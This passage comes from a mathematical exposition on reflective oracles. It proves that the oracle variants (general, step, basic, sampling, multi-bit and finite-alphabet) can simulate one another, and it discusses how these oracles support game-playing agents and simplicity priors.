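The machine almost surely halts because it has a one-half chance of stopping in each round. This is true with any oracle, even one whose answers are wrong.

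For the other two claims, suppose the search continued forever. The interval would shrink to a point x, and the oracle's answers would be the binary digits of x. The real search stops in round k with probability 2^(−k) and returns the k-th digit. For a given sequence of answers, it therefore returns 1 with probability x, the sum of 2^(−k) over the rounds with answer 1. Since the oracle may answer at random, x may be random too, and the overall probability that τM returns 1 is the expected value of x.

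The last step is to bound x. The upper end of the interval moves only when the oracle answers 0. A general oracle never answers 0 at a threshold below P(M returns 1), so the upper end, and therefore x, never falls below that probability. Similarly, the oracle never answers 1 at a threshold above 1 − P(M returns 0), so x never exceeds that number. The expected value of x lies between the same bounds, which proves both claims.

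If M already returns 0 or 1 almost surely, the bounds are equal and τM has the same output distribution as M. Otherwise, τM divides the probability that M returns neither 0 nor 1 between those two outputs. For H, suppose the oracle tosses a fair coin at every threshold from 1/4 to 3/4. The search ends at 1/4 with probability 1/4, at 3/4 with probability 1/4, and otherwise at a point uniformly distributed between them. The average is 1/2, so τH returns 1 with probability 1/2.

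Leike and colleagues define the completion of a machine under a general oracle as this expected limit. A different search could give a different completion. For example, an oracle might answer 0 about H from 1/4 to 1/2 and 1 above 1/2 up to 3/4. The usual search gets 0 at 1/2 and 1/4, then only 1s, so it converges to 1/4. A search that starts at 2/3 and then halves the interval at each step converges to 3/4. With a step oracle, every such search finds the same cutoff.

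Eisenstat used the lemma to list functions in a way that ordinary computability does not allow. The i-th function in the list maps n to f(i, n), the probability that the totalized version of machine number i returns 1 when n is written into the machine's program. The list contains every function g from whole numbers to probabilities for which some machine almost surely returns 0 or 1 for each n and returns 1 with probability g(n).

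No computer program can list all the functions that always-halting programs compute, because changing every entry on the list's diagonal would give another such function that is not on the list. With a reflective oracle, a complete list of this sort can exist. If f(n, n) is the value of the nth function at n, then the function 1 − f(n, n) is also on the list, at some position i. So f(i, i) = 1 − f(i, i), which gives f(i, i) = 1/2 instead of a contradiction. Lawvere's fixed-point theorem derives fixed points from such complete lists, and Eisenstat calls the existence of this list a converse Lawvere theorem.

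### Agents in worlds that may run forever

The lemma also helps agents whose world program may not halt. Suppose action 0 always gives utility 1. With action 1, the world halts half the time and gives utility 0, and otherwise runs forever. Action 0 looks at least as good whatever utility we assign to the runs that never halt. But the agent's usual comparison machine runs the world once for each action, so it halts and returns 0 with probability only 1/2. Because this is not greater than 1/2, the two-sided rule lets the oracle recommend either action.

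The agent can avoid this by totalizing the result of each action separately. Let U₁ be a machine that runs the world with action 1, looks up the utility u of the outcome, and returns 1 with probability u. Let U₀ do the same for action 0. The new comparison machine runs τU₁ and τU₀ and uses their outputs as the two utilities. τU₀ always returns 1, and τU₁ returns 1 with some probability c between 0 and 1/2. The comparison machine therefore returns 1 with probability

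(c − 1 + 1)/2 = c/2,

which is at most 1/4. It almost surely halts, so the oracle must answer 0 and the agent takes action 0.

With several players, one can totalize each player's result for every list of actions. The oracle then determines each payoff, even when the world might run forever, and the proof of Theorem 4.1 shows that the agents play a Nash equilibrium of the game with those payoffs.

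This game may not be the one the designer intended. Suppose a program referees Matching Pennies but sometimes runs forever. If each player totalizes a separate machine for their own payoff, the oracle may count an unfinished game as a win for both. This can't happen if both payoffs come from one totalized machine that returns the winner, because the payoffs then always add up to 1.

### A general oracle can simulate a step oracle

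The totalizing lemma also implies that the looser definition is as powerful as the stricter one. None of the papers on reflective oracles discussed here seems to state this result, so each step needs checking.

Let O be a general oracle. We need a program that uses O to answer queries as a step oracle O′ would, including queries about machines that call O′. To do this, we replace each query about a machine M with the same query about a totalized M. Since M may call O′, which doesn't exist yet, we must also translate M's calls.

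For each machine M, let M* be a machine that runs M but translates its oracle calls. Whenever M sends a query (K, p), M* sends (τK*, p) to O and passes the answer back to M. Here τK* is the totalized version of K*. M* only has to write out the code of τK*, not run it, so the translation finishes. Kleene's theorem allows the translating program to include its own code in what it writes.

Define O′ by letting it answer (M, p) with O's answer to (τM*, p). Then:

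1. *M has the same output distribution with O′ as M\* has with O.* Whenever M calls O′, it receives a 1 with the same probability as M* does when it sends the translated query to O. Separate calls are independent in both cases.
2. *O′ has a single cutoff for M.* The machine τM* almost surely returns 0 or 1. Let q be the probability that it returns 1. O must be right about such a machine, so it answers 1 to (τM*, p) when p is below q and 0 when p is above q. By definition, O′ gives the same answers about M.
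3. *The cutoff is within the required bounds.* By the lemma, q is at least the probability that M* returns 1 and at most 1 minus the probability that it returns 0. By step 1, these are also the probabilities for M with O′.

So O′ is a step reflective oracle, and a program with access to O can answer any of its queries with a single call.

Because it asks O directly instead of searching for q, the program always gets an answer, even when q equals p.

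A step oracle is already a general oracle, so the other direction needs no proof. The two definitions are therefore equally powerful in the sense of simulation. A particular O can still be more powerful than the O′ built from it, because the construction uses O's answers only about machines of the form K* and τK*, and these machines query O only about one another. O could encode an arbitrarily complicated sequence in its answers about other machines that toss a fair coin, and O′ need not contain any information about that sequence.

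### The basic rule is also strong enough

Step 3 of the argument used the two-sided rule. An oracle that satisfies only the basic rule could answer 0 to every question about a machine such as H, and the totalized version of H would never return 1. But a different translation lets a basic oracle simulate a general one. This translation replaces a question about a machine that may not halt with a question about a statistical test that halts whenever the two-sided rule requires a particular answer.

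For a machine N and a threshold p, let Q(N, p) be a program that works in stages. At stage n, it does 2n³ independent runs of N, each for at most n steps. It returns 1 if the share of runs that returned 1 is greater than p + 1/n, and 0 if the share that returned 0 is greater than 1 − p + 1/n. Otherwise it goes on to the next stage.

Suppose N returns 1 with probability greater than p. As n grows, the share of 1s approaches that probability and the threshold p + 1/n falls toward p, so the program almost surely halts. It can return 0 by mistake at stage n only if the share of 0s is more than 1/n above its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the chance of this is at most e^(−4n). These bounds add up to less than 2% over all stages, so the program returns 1 more than 98% of the time. By the same reasoning, if N returns 0 with probability greater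 than 1 − p, the program almost surely halts and returns 0 more than 98% of the time.

In both cases the basic rule applies to Q(N, p), so the oracle must answer the query (Q(N, p), 1/2) with 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, each with certainty. The two-sided rule requires the same answers about N at threshold p. If neither case holds, the test may run forever, but then the two-sided rule allows any answer.

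As before, we must also translate the machines' own oracle calls. M* is now M with each query (K, p) replaced by (Q(K*, p), 1/2), and the simulated oracle answers (M, p) with the basic oracle's answer to (Q(M*, p), 1/2). M has the same output distribution with the simulated oracle as M* has with the basic one, so the simulated oracle satisfies the two-sided rule. A second, totalizing translation turns the simulated oracle into a step oracle.

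The basic, general and step definitions therefore all allow the same simulations, although the basic definition seems to guarantee much less. The general and step definitions are more convenient because a program can query a machine without first translating it.

### Samples instead of thresholds

Christiano suggested a simpler oracle in the discussion of the late-2014 version. It takes only a machine M, with no threshold, and returns a random bit. If M almost surely returns 0 or 1, the bit has the same distribution as M's output. If M may run forever, the oracle fills in the missing output arbitrarily. Writing s(M) for the probability that this *sampling oracle* returns 1, the requirement is

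P(M returns 1) ≤ s(M) ≤ 1 − P(M returns 0).

The existence proof needs only one table, which lists s(M) for every machine. One updates each entry according to the machine's first step, as in the table for eval in the 2015 proof. If M begins by asking for a sample of K, and continues as N after a 0 and as N′ after a 1, its new entry is

(1 − s(K)) · s(N) + s(K) · s(N′).

Machines that halt get the value they return, and one can assign 0 to any that halt without returning a bit. The rules determine each new entry uniquely, as a continuous function of the old ones. Christiano pointed out that one can therefore use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous function from a compact convex set in finitely many dimensions to itself leaves some point unchanged. Because the table has infinitely many entries, the proof needs the extension of this theorem by Schauder and Tychonoff.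 The induction on the number of steps then gives the required bounds on s(M).

A threshold oracle may answer a tied query about a fair coin with any probability, but a sampling oracle must return a fair coin toss. The sampling oracle has more freedom with an echo machine, which asks for a sample of its own output and returns it unchanged. Any value of s from 0 to 1 is consistent for this machine, while the threshold version allows only 0, 1/2 and 1.

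A threshold oracle can simulate a sampling oracle. A program answers a request for a sample of M by running the totalized version of M and returning the result, after translating M's own requests in the same way. The search halts after finitely many threshold queries.

Going from samples to thresholds is harder. If M returns 1 with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, every finite sequence of samples is possible whether that probability is above or below p. A program that samples M and then stops can therefore determine with high confidence, but not with certainty, which side of p the probability is on.

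If M makes no oracle calls, a program can avoid this problem by working through all of M's possible coin tosses and adding up the probability of those that lead to each output. It returns 1 once P(M returns 1) is provably above p, or 0 once P(M returns 0) is provably above 1 − p. The program is deterministic, so if it halts, a sample of its output gives the right answer with certainty. The method doesn't extend directly to machines that use the sampling oracle, because the program would also need the exact probabilities of the oracle's replies.

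Fallenstein replied to Christiano that the difficulty comes from the jump at the threshold. Let X be a machine and let M be a program that returns the threshold oracle's answer to (X, p). The oracle must answer 0 to (M, q) when its probability of answering 1 to (X, p) is below q, and must answer 1 when that probability is above q. No continuous function does this, which is why the threshold oracle needs Kakutani's theorem.

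Only this direction causes problems. Fallenstein also gave a formula that recovers a machine's probability of returning 1 from the oracle's threshold answers. The formula is an infinite sum that gives the probability that the totalizing search returns 1, and it is continuous because later answers contribute less and less.

Fallenstein's rule of thumb was that exact optimality generally needs Kakutani's theorem, while optimality up to a small error does not. Agents with a sampling oracle show how small the error can be. Let each agent take an odd number n of samples from its comparison machine and choose the action that the majority favours. If one action is better by δ, the machine favours it with probability (1 + δ)/2, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the majority is wrong by e^(−nδ²/2). The agent's expected loss is therefore at most

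δ · e^(−nδ²/2),

which is never more than about 0.61/√n. Agents that take 10,001 samples each lose at most about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than that by changing strategy.

Play differs from the exact equilibrium in the version of Matching Pennies where matching on 0 earns only 1/2. In the exact equilibrium, the matching player tosses a fair coin, which leaves the opponent indifferent, and the opponent plays 1 a third of the time. With 10,001 samples, the opponent would play 1 half the time if its two actions were tied. For the opponent to play 1 only a third of the time, the matching player has to play 1 about 50.2% of the time, so that the opponent's samples slightly favor playing 0. The opponent could earn only about 0.0014 more by always playing 0.

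## Multi-bit oracles and their reduction to single bits

A single-bit oracle is enough for an agent comparing two actions, but a predictor has to forecast a long sequence of bits. For this purpose, Benya_Fallenstein introduced an oracle that answers questions about machines that write a *stream* of bits, one at a time. A stream machine can only move forward on its output tape, so it never erases a bit. The stream is infinite unless the machine halts or runs on without writing more bits.

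A query is now a triple (M, x, q), where M is a stream machine, x is a finite string of bits and q is a rational threshold. It asks whether M's output begins with x with probability greater than q. As in the 2015 existence proof, two tables describe the oracle:

- query(M, x, q) is the probability that the oracle answers 1.
- eval(M) is a probability distribution over infinite streams, which the oracle attributes to M. The number eval(M)(x) is the probability that a stream drawn from this distribution begins with x.

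The tables must meet three conditions:

- *Additivity.* The empty string has probability 1, and eval(M)(x0) + eval(M)(x1) = eval(M)(x) for every string x.
- *Lower bound.* eval(M)(x) is at least the probability that M's output really begins with x when M runs with this oracle.
- *Correct answers.* The oracle always answers 1 if eval(M)(x) is greater than q and always answers 0 if it is less. At a tie it may randomise.

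The last condition follows the convention of Fallenstein and colleagues, in which 1 means the probability is above the threshold. The multi-bit post of January 2015 describes a query as a test of whether the probability is greater than q, but its oracle returns 1 when q is larger. Swapping 0 and 1 converts one convention into the other.

Additivity and the lower bound together imply an upper bound. If M's output departs from x, it begins with a string that matches x until its last bit. The oracle gives each such string at least its true probability, so eval(M)(x) is at most 1 minus the probability that M's output departs from x. If M is certain to output at least as many bits as x contains, the two bounds are equal, so eval(M)(x) is the true probability.

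The liar machine has a counterpart that writes a stream of bits. After writing a string x of n bits, machine D queries the oracle on whether the probability that D's output begins with x followed by 1 is greater than 2^(−(n+1)). It writes 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The first bit works like the liar machine, so it must be 1 with probability 1/2. If every string of n bits has probability 2^(−n), the same reasoning applies to the next bit, because the oracle would be wrong if it answered yes with any probability other than 1/2. D therefore writes a perfectly random stream without tossing any coins.

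### A simplicity prior in one machine

Fallenstein wanted multi-bit queries for Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence by weighting all programs, with more weight on shorter ones. A natural setup uses a sampler, a machine that picks a program with probability proportional to 2^(−length) and then runs it. The predictor would ask the oracle about the sampler's output.

Some programs the sampler picks will stop writing output. Under the always-0 rule of late 2014, an oracle would answer 0 to every question about the sampler's output, because the sampler might not produce any. Fallenstein had found ways around this, which jessicata calls "protecting" queries, but they complicated the prior.

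With a multi-bit oracle, the predictor can simply ask about the sampler. The oracle fills in whatever is missing, and eval(sampler) is a proper distribution over infinite streams. Suppose the sampler picks a program M′ with probability C. It then writes x at least C times as often as M′ does, so by the lower bound

eval(sampler)(x) ≥ C · P(M′'s output begins with x).

This is the property a simplicity prior needs, because it means the predictor never does worse than M′ by more than a constant factor.

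The inequality uses the probability that M′ actually writes a string, not the probability the oracle assigns to it. If M′ writes 11 half the time and otherwise writes nothing, eval(M′)(11) could be 1, but the lower bound guarantees the sampler only C/2. Fallenstein's formal definition gives a stronger guarantee because it requires eval to satisfy the same kind of step-by-step equations as in the existence proof. It adds an equation for writing. If M writes a bit, eval(M) must give that bit probability 1 and then follow the distribution for the next state.

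Let N be the state in which the sampler has picked M′ and is about to run it. The sampler reaches N with probability C, so the equations imply that eval(sampler)(x) is at least C · eval(N)(x). The bound also covers the output that the oracle fills in after M′ stops writing.

### When one single-bit query is enough

A multi-bit oracle can simulate a single-bit one. Given a machine M that returns one bit, let M₁ be a machine that runs M, writes the returned bit, and stops. To answer the single-bit query (M, p), a program sends the query (M₁, 1, p) to the multi-bit oracle. The cutoff is eval(M₁)(1), which is at least the probability that M returns 1 and at most 1 minus the probability that it returns 0, so the result is a step oracle. As in the earlier simulations, the program also has to translate M's oracle calls in the same way.

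The other direction is just as easy for a machine M that almost surely writes an infinite stream. To answer (M, x, q), we can use a prefix test, a program that runs M until it has written as many bits as x has, then returns 1 if they match x and 0 if they don't. The test almost surely halts, and it returns 1 with the same probability that M's output begins with x. A single-bit oracle must therefore correctly answer the query about this test at threshold q. The resulting probabilities are additive because they are the true probabilities of M's output.

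This doesn't work for machines that may stop writing. Let G be a machine that tosses a fair coin, writes 1s forever if it lands heads, and runs forever without writing anything if it lands tails. A multi-bit oracle must give each of the prefixes 1, 11, 111 and so on a probability of at least 1/2, and the prefixes 0 and 1 must have a total probability of 1.

For G, the prefix test for 1 returns 1 half the time and otherwise runs forever, so a single-bit oracle can use any cutoff from 1/2 to 1. The test for 0 returns 0 half the time and otherwise runs forever, so its cutoff can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The two tests are different programs, and the definition doesn't require the oracle to fill in their missing outputs compatibly. The cutoffs could be 1 and 1/2, which add up to 3/2, or 1/2 and 0, which add up to 1/2. The oracle could even give the prefix 1 a cutoff of 1/2 and the prefix 11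 a cutoff of 1, although every stream that begins with 11 also begins with 1.

Rescaling the numbers so that they add up correctly can break the lower bound. Suppose the cutoffs for the prefixes 1, 10 and 11 are all 1/2, which the rules allow. Dividing the probability of 1 between 10 and 11 in proportion to their cutoffs gives each 1/4, but the lower bound for 11 is 1/2.

### Rerunning the machine

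Another approach builds the distribution one bit at a time. Given the bits x so far, a program runs M until M has written one more bit than x contains. If the output begins with x, the program returns the next bit. Otherwise, it starts again with new coin tosses. The oracle fills in any missing output for this program, which gives the conditional probability of each next bit. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole string.

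The result is always additive, because the conditional probabilities of 0 and 1 after each history sum to 1. It is also correct if M almost surely writes an infinite stream, because the program then returns each bit with its true conditional probability after any history that can occur. The product of these conditional probabilities is the true probability of the string.

With G, however, the program gets stuck whenever a run writes nothing, since it cannot tell that the run will never write anything. For the first bit, it returns 1 half the time and otherwise runs forever. For the second bit, after a 1, it runs G again and the same thing happens. If the oracle fills in the missing output as 0 each time, each of the first two bits is 1 with probability 1/2, and the prefix 11 gets

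1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

G itself writes 11 half the time. It has only one chance of stopping its output, while the program that reruns it has a new chance of stopping at every bit. That program could therefore give a string of ten 1s a probability as low as 1/1024.

Starting many runs of M in parallel and using whichever first writes x can avoid getting stuck, but it favours fast runs. It would work for G, because some run would soon write a 1 and then continue with more 1s. But suppose another machine tosses a coin. On heads, it immediately writes a 1 followed by 0s forever. On tails, it waits for a thousand steps and then writes 1s forever. This machine writes 11 half the time. If the program starts a new run at every step, it will almost always find a run that landed heads before any of the slow runs has written anything. It therefore returns 0 after a 1 almost every time, and gives 11 a probability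 close to zero.

### Herreshoff's unpublished construction

The claim that a multi-bit oracle can be built from a single-bit one rests on Marcello Herreshoff's construction, mentioned earlier. Fallenstein does not explain its three tricks in the post, and says only that defining the multi-bit oracle directly seemed easier.

No written version of Herreshoff's construction appears to exist. The only comment under the post, by Cole Wyeth, is about metrizability. Two months later, jessicata published a digest listing the papers and forum posts on reflective oracles up to then, and none of them is a write-up of the construction. The later papers by Leike and colleagues and by Wyeth and colleagues work with single symbols from the start.

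The claim is still true, at least for a multi-bit oracle that meets the three conditions above. The proof below uses the idea that soon made multi-bit oracles unnecessary for prediction.

### Machines that return only the next bit

The single-bit post of early 2015 avoids stream machines by making each hypothesis a machine that reads the bits so far and returns the next one. A single-bit oracle then gives each hypothesis's conditional probabilities directly.

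Fallenstein and colleagues encountered this when extending Solomonoff induction to AIXI, where an environment has to respond to an agent's actions. They model an environment as a machine that reads the whole history of actions and observations, plus any bits of the next observation already produced, and outputs that observation's next bit.

This form also makes forecasting more direct. To find the probability that the next bit is 1 after a history x, a predictor with a multi-bit oracle has to estimate eval(x1) and eval(x) and divide the first by the second. Both numbers can be tiny. After 100 fair coin tosses, eval(x) is 2^(−100), and a binary search on the interval from 0 to 1 needs about 100 queries just to establish that it isn't zero. A single next-bit query at threshold 1/2 shows which bit is more likely.

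Recent papers have kept the next-bit form. In both Kusum and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a query consists of a machine, a history and a threshold. The history can instead be written into the machine's program, so the original single-bit oracle can already answer these queries.

### What the change of hypotheses leaves out

In the digest, jessicata writes that single-bit oracles provide "the same functionality" as multi-bit ones through conditional probabilities. This is true for hypotheses already written as next-bit machines. But a multi-bit oracle also answers questions about every stream machine, and the single-bit post doesn't show how to turn an arbitrary stream machine into a next-bit machine.

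G can be rewritten by hand. The new machine reads the history. If the history is empty, the machine tosses a coin to decide whether to return 1 or run forever. If the history consists of 1s, it returns 1. This machine gives every string the same probability as G does. The rewriting works because we know at what point G might run forever, which a general procedure would have to find out.

Some stream machines cannot be rewritten this way. Leike and colleagues point out that ordinary next-bit machines produce only some of the distributions that ordinary stream machines produce. Next-bit machines can still produce every distribution that a computer can approximate to any chosen precision, so the distributions they miss all come from stream machines that may stop writing.

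A machine that mixes its output with the halting problem shows why. It picks an integer n ≥ 0 with probability 2^(−(n+1)) and tosses a fair coin.

- If the coin lands heads, it writes n 1s and a 0, followed by 1s forever.
- If the coin lands tails, it runs the n-th ordinary program. If that program ever stops, the machine writes n 1s and a 0, followed by 0s forever. Otherwise it writes nothing.

Suppose we have seen n 1s followed by a 0. If the n-th program never stops, the coin must have landed heads, so the next bit is 1. If the program stops, heads and tails are equally likely, so the next bit is 1 with probability 1/2.

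A next-bit machine with the same distribution would have to return 1 with these probabilities. We could run it for longer and longer on all possible coin tosses and add up the probability of the runs that have returned 1. If the n-th program never stops, this total eventually rises above 1/2, which would prove that it never stops. By running the program at the same time, we could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

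A reflective oracle doesn't guarantee a solution to this problem. If a single next-bit machine had the right distribution with every reflective oracle, querying the oracle about that machine at threshold 3/4 would determine whether the n-th program halts. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can decide this with every reflective oracle.

To simulate a multi-bit oracle, however, we need only an additive distribution that gives each string at least as much probability as a given stream machine does.

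### Answering every multi-bit query

The rerunning program failed because it did not account for how the oracle had filled in the earlier bits. We can correct this by dividing by the probability the oracle has given the history so far. Wyeth and colleagues use this technique, which they describe as "pretending that it has already been completed", to build a prior over strategies. Leike and colleagues use an earlier form. The technique also works for a single stream machine.

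Let O be a general or step single-bit oracle, and let M be a stream machine. For the moment, suppose that M calls only O. Write m(x) for the probability that M's output begins with x. We define two programs that refer to each other, which Kleene's theorem allows:

- N reads a history x and returns the bit b with probability m(xb)/e(x). Otherwise it runs forever.
- Match(x) uses the totalized machine τN, which almost surely returns a bit. For each position in x, it runs τN on the bits before that position. It returns 1 if every result agrees with x, and 0 otherwise.

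The number e(x) is the probability that Match(x) returns 1. It depends only on what N does with histories shorter than x, so the definitions are not circular. We answer the multi-bit query (M, x, q) by sending the single-bit query (Match(x), q) to O.

For G, m(1) and m(11) are both 1/2. The oracle can make the first bit 1 with any probability r from 1/2 to 1. After a 1, the rerunning program returns 1 with probability 1/2 regardless of r, while N returns 1 with probability (1/2)/r. The table compares the smallest probability the prefix 11 can have.

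| Probability r that the first bit is 1 | Smallest probability of 11 when rerunning G | Probability that N returns 1 after a 1 | Smallest probability of 11 with N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the oracle adds nothing to the probability that the first bit is 1, N has no chance of falling silent again. If the oracle treats all of G's silent runs as writing a 1, those runs become part of the history, and N lets the oracle determine their next bit.

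### Checking the construction

*The program N can be written.* N doesn't have the exact values of m(xb) and e(x), but it can compute increasingly tight bounds on both. Match(x) almost surely halts, so N can use O to repeatedly narrow an interval containing e(x). For m(xb), N uses a program that runs M for k steps and returns 1 if the output so far begins with xb, and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, so N can also use O to find its probability of returning 1, which rises to m(xb) as k increases.

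Wyeth and colleagues say it is unclear whether one can approximate a machine's output probabilities from below in this way when the machine uses a random oracle. The time limit resolves this because it ensures that the machine always halts, and the oracle must be correct about such machines.

N divides lower bounds for m(xb) by upper bounds for e(x) to get lower bounds that rise to m(xb)/e(x). It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 digit by digit, as in the earlier comparison of approximated utilities, but here it has only lower bounds. As these rise, N assigns separate pieces of the interval from 0 to 1 to the two outputs, and it returns a bit once the digits drawn guarantee that the number lies in one of that bit's pieces. The pieces for b have a total length of m(xb)/e(x), so N returns b with that probability. If the number lies in no piece, N runs forever. Wyeth and colleagues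 use the same sampling method.

*The probabilities are additive.* Match always returns 1 for the empty string, because there is nothing to compare, so e is 1 there. For any history x, τN almost surely returns 0 or 1, so e(x0) + e(x1) = e(x).

*The probabilities meet the lower bound.* We show by induction that e(x) ≥ m(x) for every string. Both are 1 for the empty string. Suppose that the inequality holds for x and that e(x) is positive. The probabilities that N needs for its two outputs add up to

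(m(x0) + m(x1))/e(x) ≤ m(x)/e(x) ≤ 1,

so N never has to assign more than the whole interval. By the totalizing lemma, τN returns each bit b at least as often as N does. Therefore

e(xb) = e(x) · P(τN returns b after x) ≥ e(x) · m(xb)/e(x) = m(xb).

If e(x) is 0, then m(x) is 0 as well, and so is m(xb). This completes the induction.

*The answers are correct.* Match(x) almost surely returns 0 or 1, and it returns 1 with probability e(x). O must therefore answer 1 when e(x) is greater than q and 0 when it is less.

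So far, M has called only the single-bit oracle. In a full simulation, M and the machines in its queries call the multi-bit oracle that we are constructing. As in the earlier proofs, we translate each multi-bit query (K, y, q) into a single-bit query about the Match program for K and y, which we build from the translated version of K. The argument above applies to the translated machine, so every single-bit oracle can simulate some multi-bit oracle, with one single-bit call per multi-bit query.

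The simulation gives the correct probabilities for machines that almost surely write infinite streams, because m is already additive for these machines. If e were greater than m for one string, it would be less than m for another string of the same length, which the lower bound rules out.

### What survives the simulation

The construction also shows that prediction loses little by switching to next-bit hypotheses. For every stream machine, it gives a next-bit machine N whose completed distribution assigns each string at least as much probability as the stream machine does. With a step oracle, this distribution belongs to the class over which Kusum's predictor is optimal, so a predictor that does well against every hypothesis in that class also does well against every stream machine.

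In the halting problem example, N can match the stream machine's probabilities from above without revealing which programs stop. If the n-th program runs forever, the oracle can fill in the missing output as though the program had stopped, so the bit after n 1s and a 0 is uncertain. The stream machine's own distribution would make that bit certain to be 1.

The simulated oracle may not satisfy Fallenstein's stricter equations, which make eval follow each step of a computation. A machine and the same machine one step later lead to different versions of N, which a single-bit oracle can complete in different ways. For the simplicity prior, the simulated oracle guarantees that the sampler gives enough weight only to what each program actually writes, not to what the oracle fills in for it. Fallenstein describes Herreshoff's result briefly and does not say whether that construction satisfied the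 stricter equations.

Agents with a multi-bit oracle can play the games of Theorem 4.1 by asking only about the first bit that their comparison machines write. For these queries the oracle acts as a step oracle, so the agents play a Nash equilibrium. But simulating the multi-bit oracle with a single-bit one may change which equilibrium they play. In the coordination game of Ann and Bob, suppose a single-bit oracle makes them play up-left. If they use the multi-bit oracle built from it, their questions become single-bit queries about different programs, and the single-bit oracle may answer these as though the players had settled on down-right, which is equally consistent.

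## Oracles for more than two symbols

Multi-bit oracles can forecast long streams, but each symbol in a stream is 0 or 1. Many games offer more than two moves. In rock-paper-scissors, a player forecasting an opponent's move needs a probability for each of three options. In a game with many rounds, the player also needs to forecast its own observations, which may have hundreds of possible values.

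Leike and colleagues use a binary oracle. They limit agents to two actions and write each *percept*, an observation and its reward, as a string that the oracle completes one bit at a time. Wyeth and colleagues instead define an oracle for machines that return a symbol from any finite alphabet, so each action and percept can have its own symbol.

In the announcement *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*, Wyeth lists the larger alphabets among the new results but says that the paper mostly expands on definitions and algorithms the 2016 paper left implicit. This suggests that a larger alphabet makes theorems easier to state without making the oracle more powerful, which is true when power is judged by simulation.

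### One cutoff per symbol

Let M be a machine that reads a history x and returns a symbol from a finite alphabet. A query now also names a symbol a, and asks whether M returns a after x with probability greater than p. Write P(a) for the true probability that M returns a when it runs with the oracle. The oracle is reflective if, for every machine and history, there is a cutoff q(a) for each symbol such that

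- q(a) ≥ P(a) for every symbol a,
- the cutoffs for all the symbols add up to 1, and
- the oracle answers 1 to a query about a when p is below q(a) and 0 when p is above q(a). It may randomise when p equals q(a).

Wyeth and colleagues also list an upper bound, that q(a) is at most 1 minus the total probability of the other symbols, and point out that it follows from the first two conditions. The other cutoffs are at least as large as the true probabilities of their symbols, so q(a) can't be larger than what is left. If M almost surely returns a symbol, the two bounds are equal and q(a) is the true probability of a.

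A machine that halts with an output outside the alphabet counts as returning nothing, just like one that runs forever. In both cases the oracle distributes the missing probability among the symbols.

With two symbols, the definition reduces to the step oracle, because the cutoff for 0 is 1 minus the cutoff for 1. A program can answer a query about 0 at threshold p by asking about 1 at threshold 1 − p and reversing the answer.

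### Why the cutoffs must add up to 1

Suppose the alphabet consists of rock, paper and scissors, and let J be a machine that never halts. With a single-bit oracle, one could try to forecast J's move with three test programs, one for each move. Each test runs J and returns 1 if J returns that move and 0 if it returns another. None of the tests halts, so the oracle can give each of them any cutoff from 0 to 1. The three cutoffs could be (0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 1), and neither is a probability distribution.

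An agent could not use these numbers as a forecast. Let a win pay 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. Paper then has an apparent value of

1 · q(rock) + 1/2 · q(paper) + 0 · q(scissors).

With cutoffs of (1, 1, 1), this value is 3/2, although no payoff exceeds 1. With cutoffs of (0, 0, 0), every move appears to be worth 0, although choosing a move at random gives an expected payoff of 1/2 against any opponent.

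A program also couldn't use these cutoffs to simulate the opponent. The natural method is to lay intervals of lengths q(rock), q(paper) and q(scissors) end to end from 0, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and return the move whose interval contains it. With (0, 0, 0), every interval has length 0, so the program never returns a move. With (1, 1, 1), rock's interval covers the whole range, so the program always returns rock, even though paper's cutoff is also 1. If the cutoffs add up to 1, the program almost surely returns a move, and it returns each move with the right probability. It can find the ends of the intervals by binary search, and the random number lands exactly on an end with probability 0.

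Asking about only two of the moves and giving the third whatever is left can fail, because the cutoffs for rock and paper could both be 1, which would leave −1 for scissors. The method works with two symbols because one cutoff between 0 and 1 always leaves a remainder between 0 and 1. The original definition therefore did not need a separate condition on the sum.

Rescaling the cutoffs also fails, because it is impossible for (0, 0, 0) and can break the lower bound in other cases, as it does for multi-bit queries.

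### Why the general definition is harder to extend

A general oracle can randomise in any way within the range that a machine's missing output leaves open, so it may have no cutoffs to add up. Wyeth and colleagues note that Leike and colleagues specified this looser definition only for two symbols and that it is not easy to extend directly. With two symbols, one can search for the probability of a 1, use the average result of the search as its completed probability, and assign the remaining probability to 0.

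With three symbols, one could run a separate search for each symbol and require the average results to add up to 1, but whether they do can depend on how the program searches. Suppose that, for the machine J, a general oracle answers 1 with probability 1/3 at every threshold between 0 and 1, whichever symbol the query names. A search that repeatedly halves its interval then ends, on average, a third of the way up its starting interval. If that interval runs from 0 to 1, the average is 1/3 for each symbol, and the three averages add up to 1.

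Now suppose the search asks about 2/3 first and only then starts halving. It continues in the upper part with probability 1/3, where it ends at 7/9 on average, and otherwise in the lower part, where it ends at 2/9 on average. The overall average is

1/3 × 7/9 + 2/3 × 2/9 = 11/27,

so the three averages add up to 11/9. The same oracle would pass the test with one search and fail it with another. A step oracle avoids this.

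### The existence proof

In Fallenstein and colleagues' proof, eval(M) is a single number between 0 and 1. For a larger alphabet, Wyeth and colleagues make it a list of probabilities, one per symbol, that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is a *simplex*, which for three symbols is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

Only the rules for halting change:

- If M halts with a symbol, its new entry is the corner for that symbol.
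- If M halts with anything else, its new entry can be any point of the simplex.

Otherwise, M's new entry is still a weighted average of old ones. A weighted average of points in a simplex is also in the simplex, so every pair of tables still has at least one correction. The simplex is compact and convex, and the rules for the oracle's answers apply to each symbol separately, so the rest of the proof is the same as before.

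The condition on the sum therefore needs no separate rule, because the tables can contain only lists that satisfy it. The only rule for J is that its entry must equal the entry for its next state, so J's entry can be any point of the triangle. If each probability could vary independently between 0 and 1, the lists would fill a cube, and J's entry could be (0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 1).

### Players with different moves

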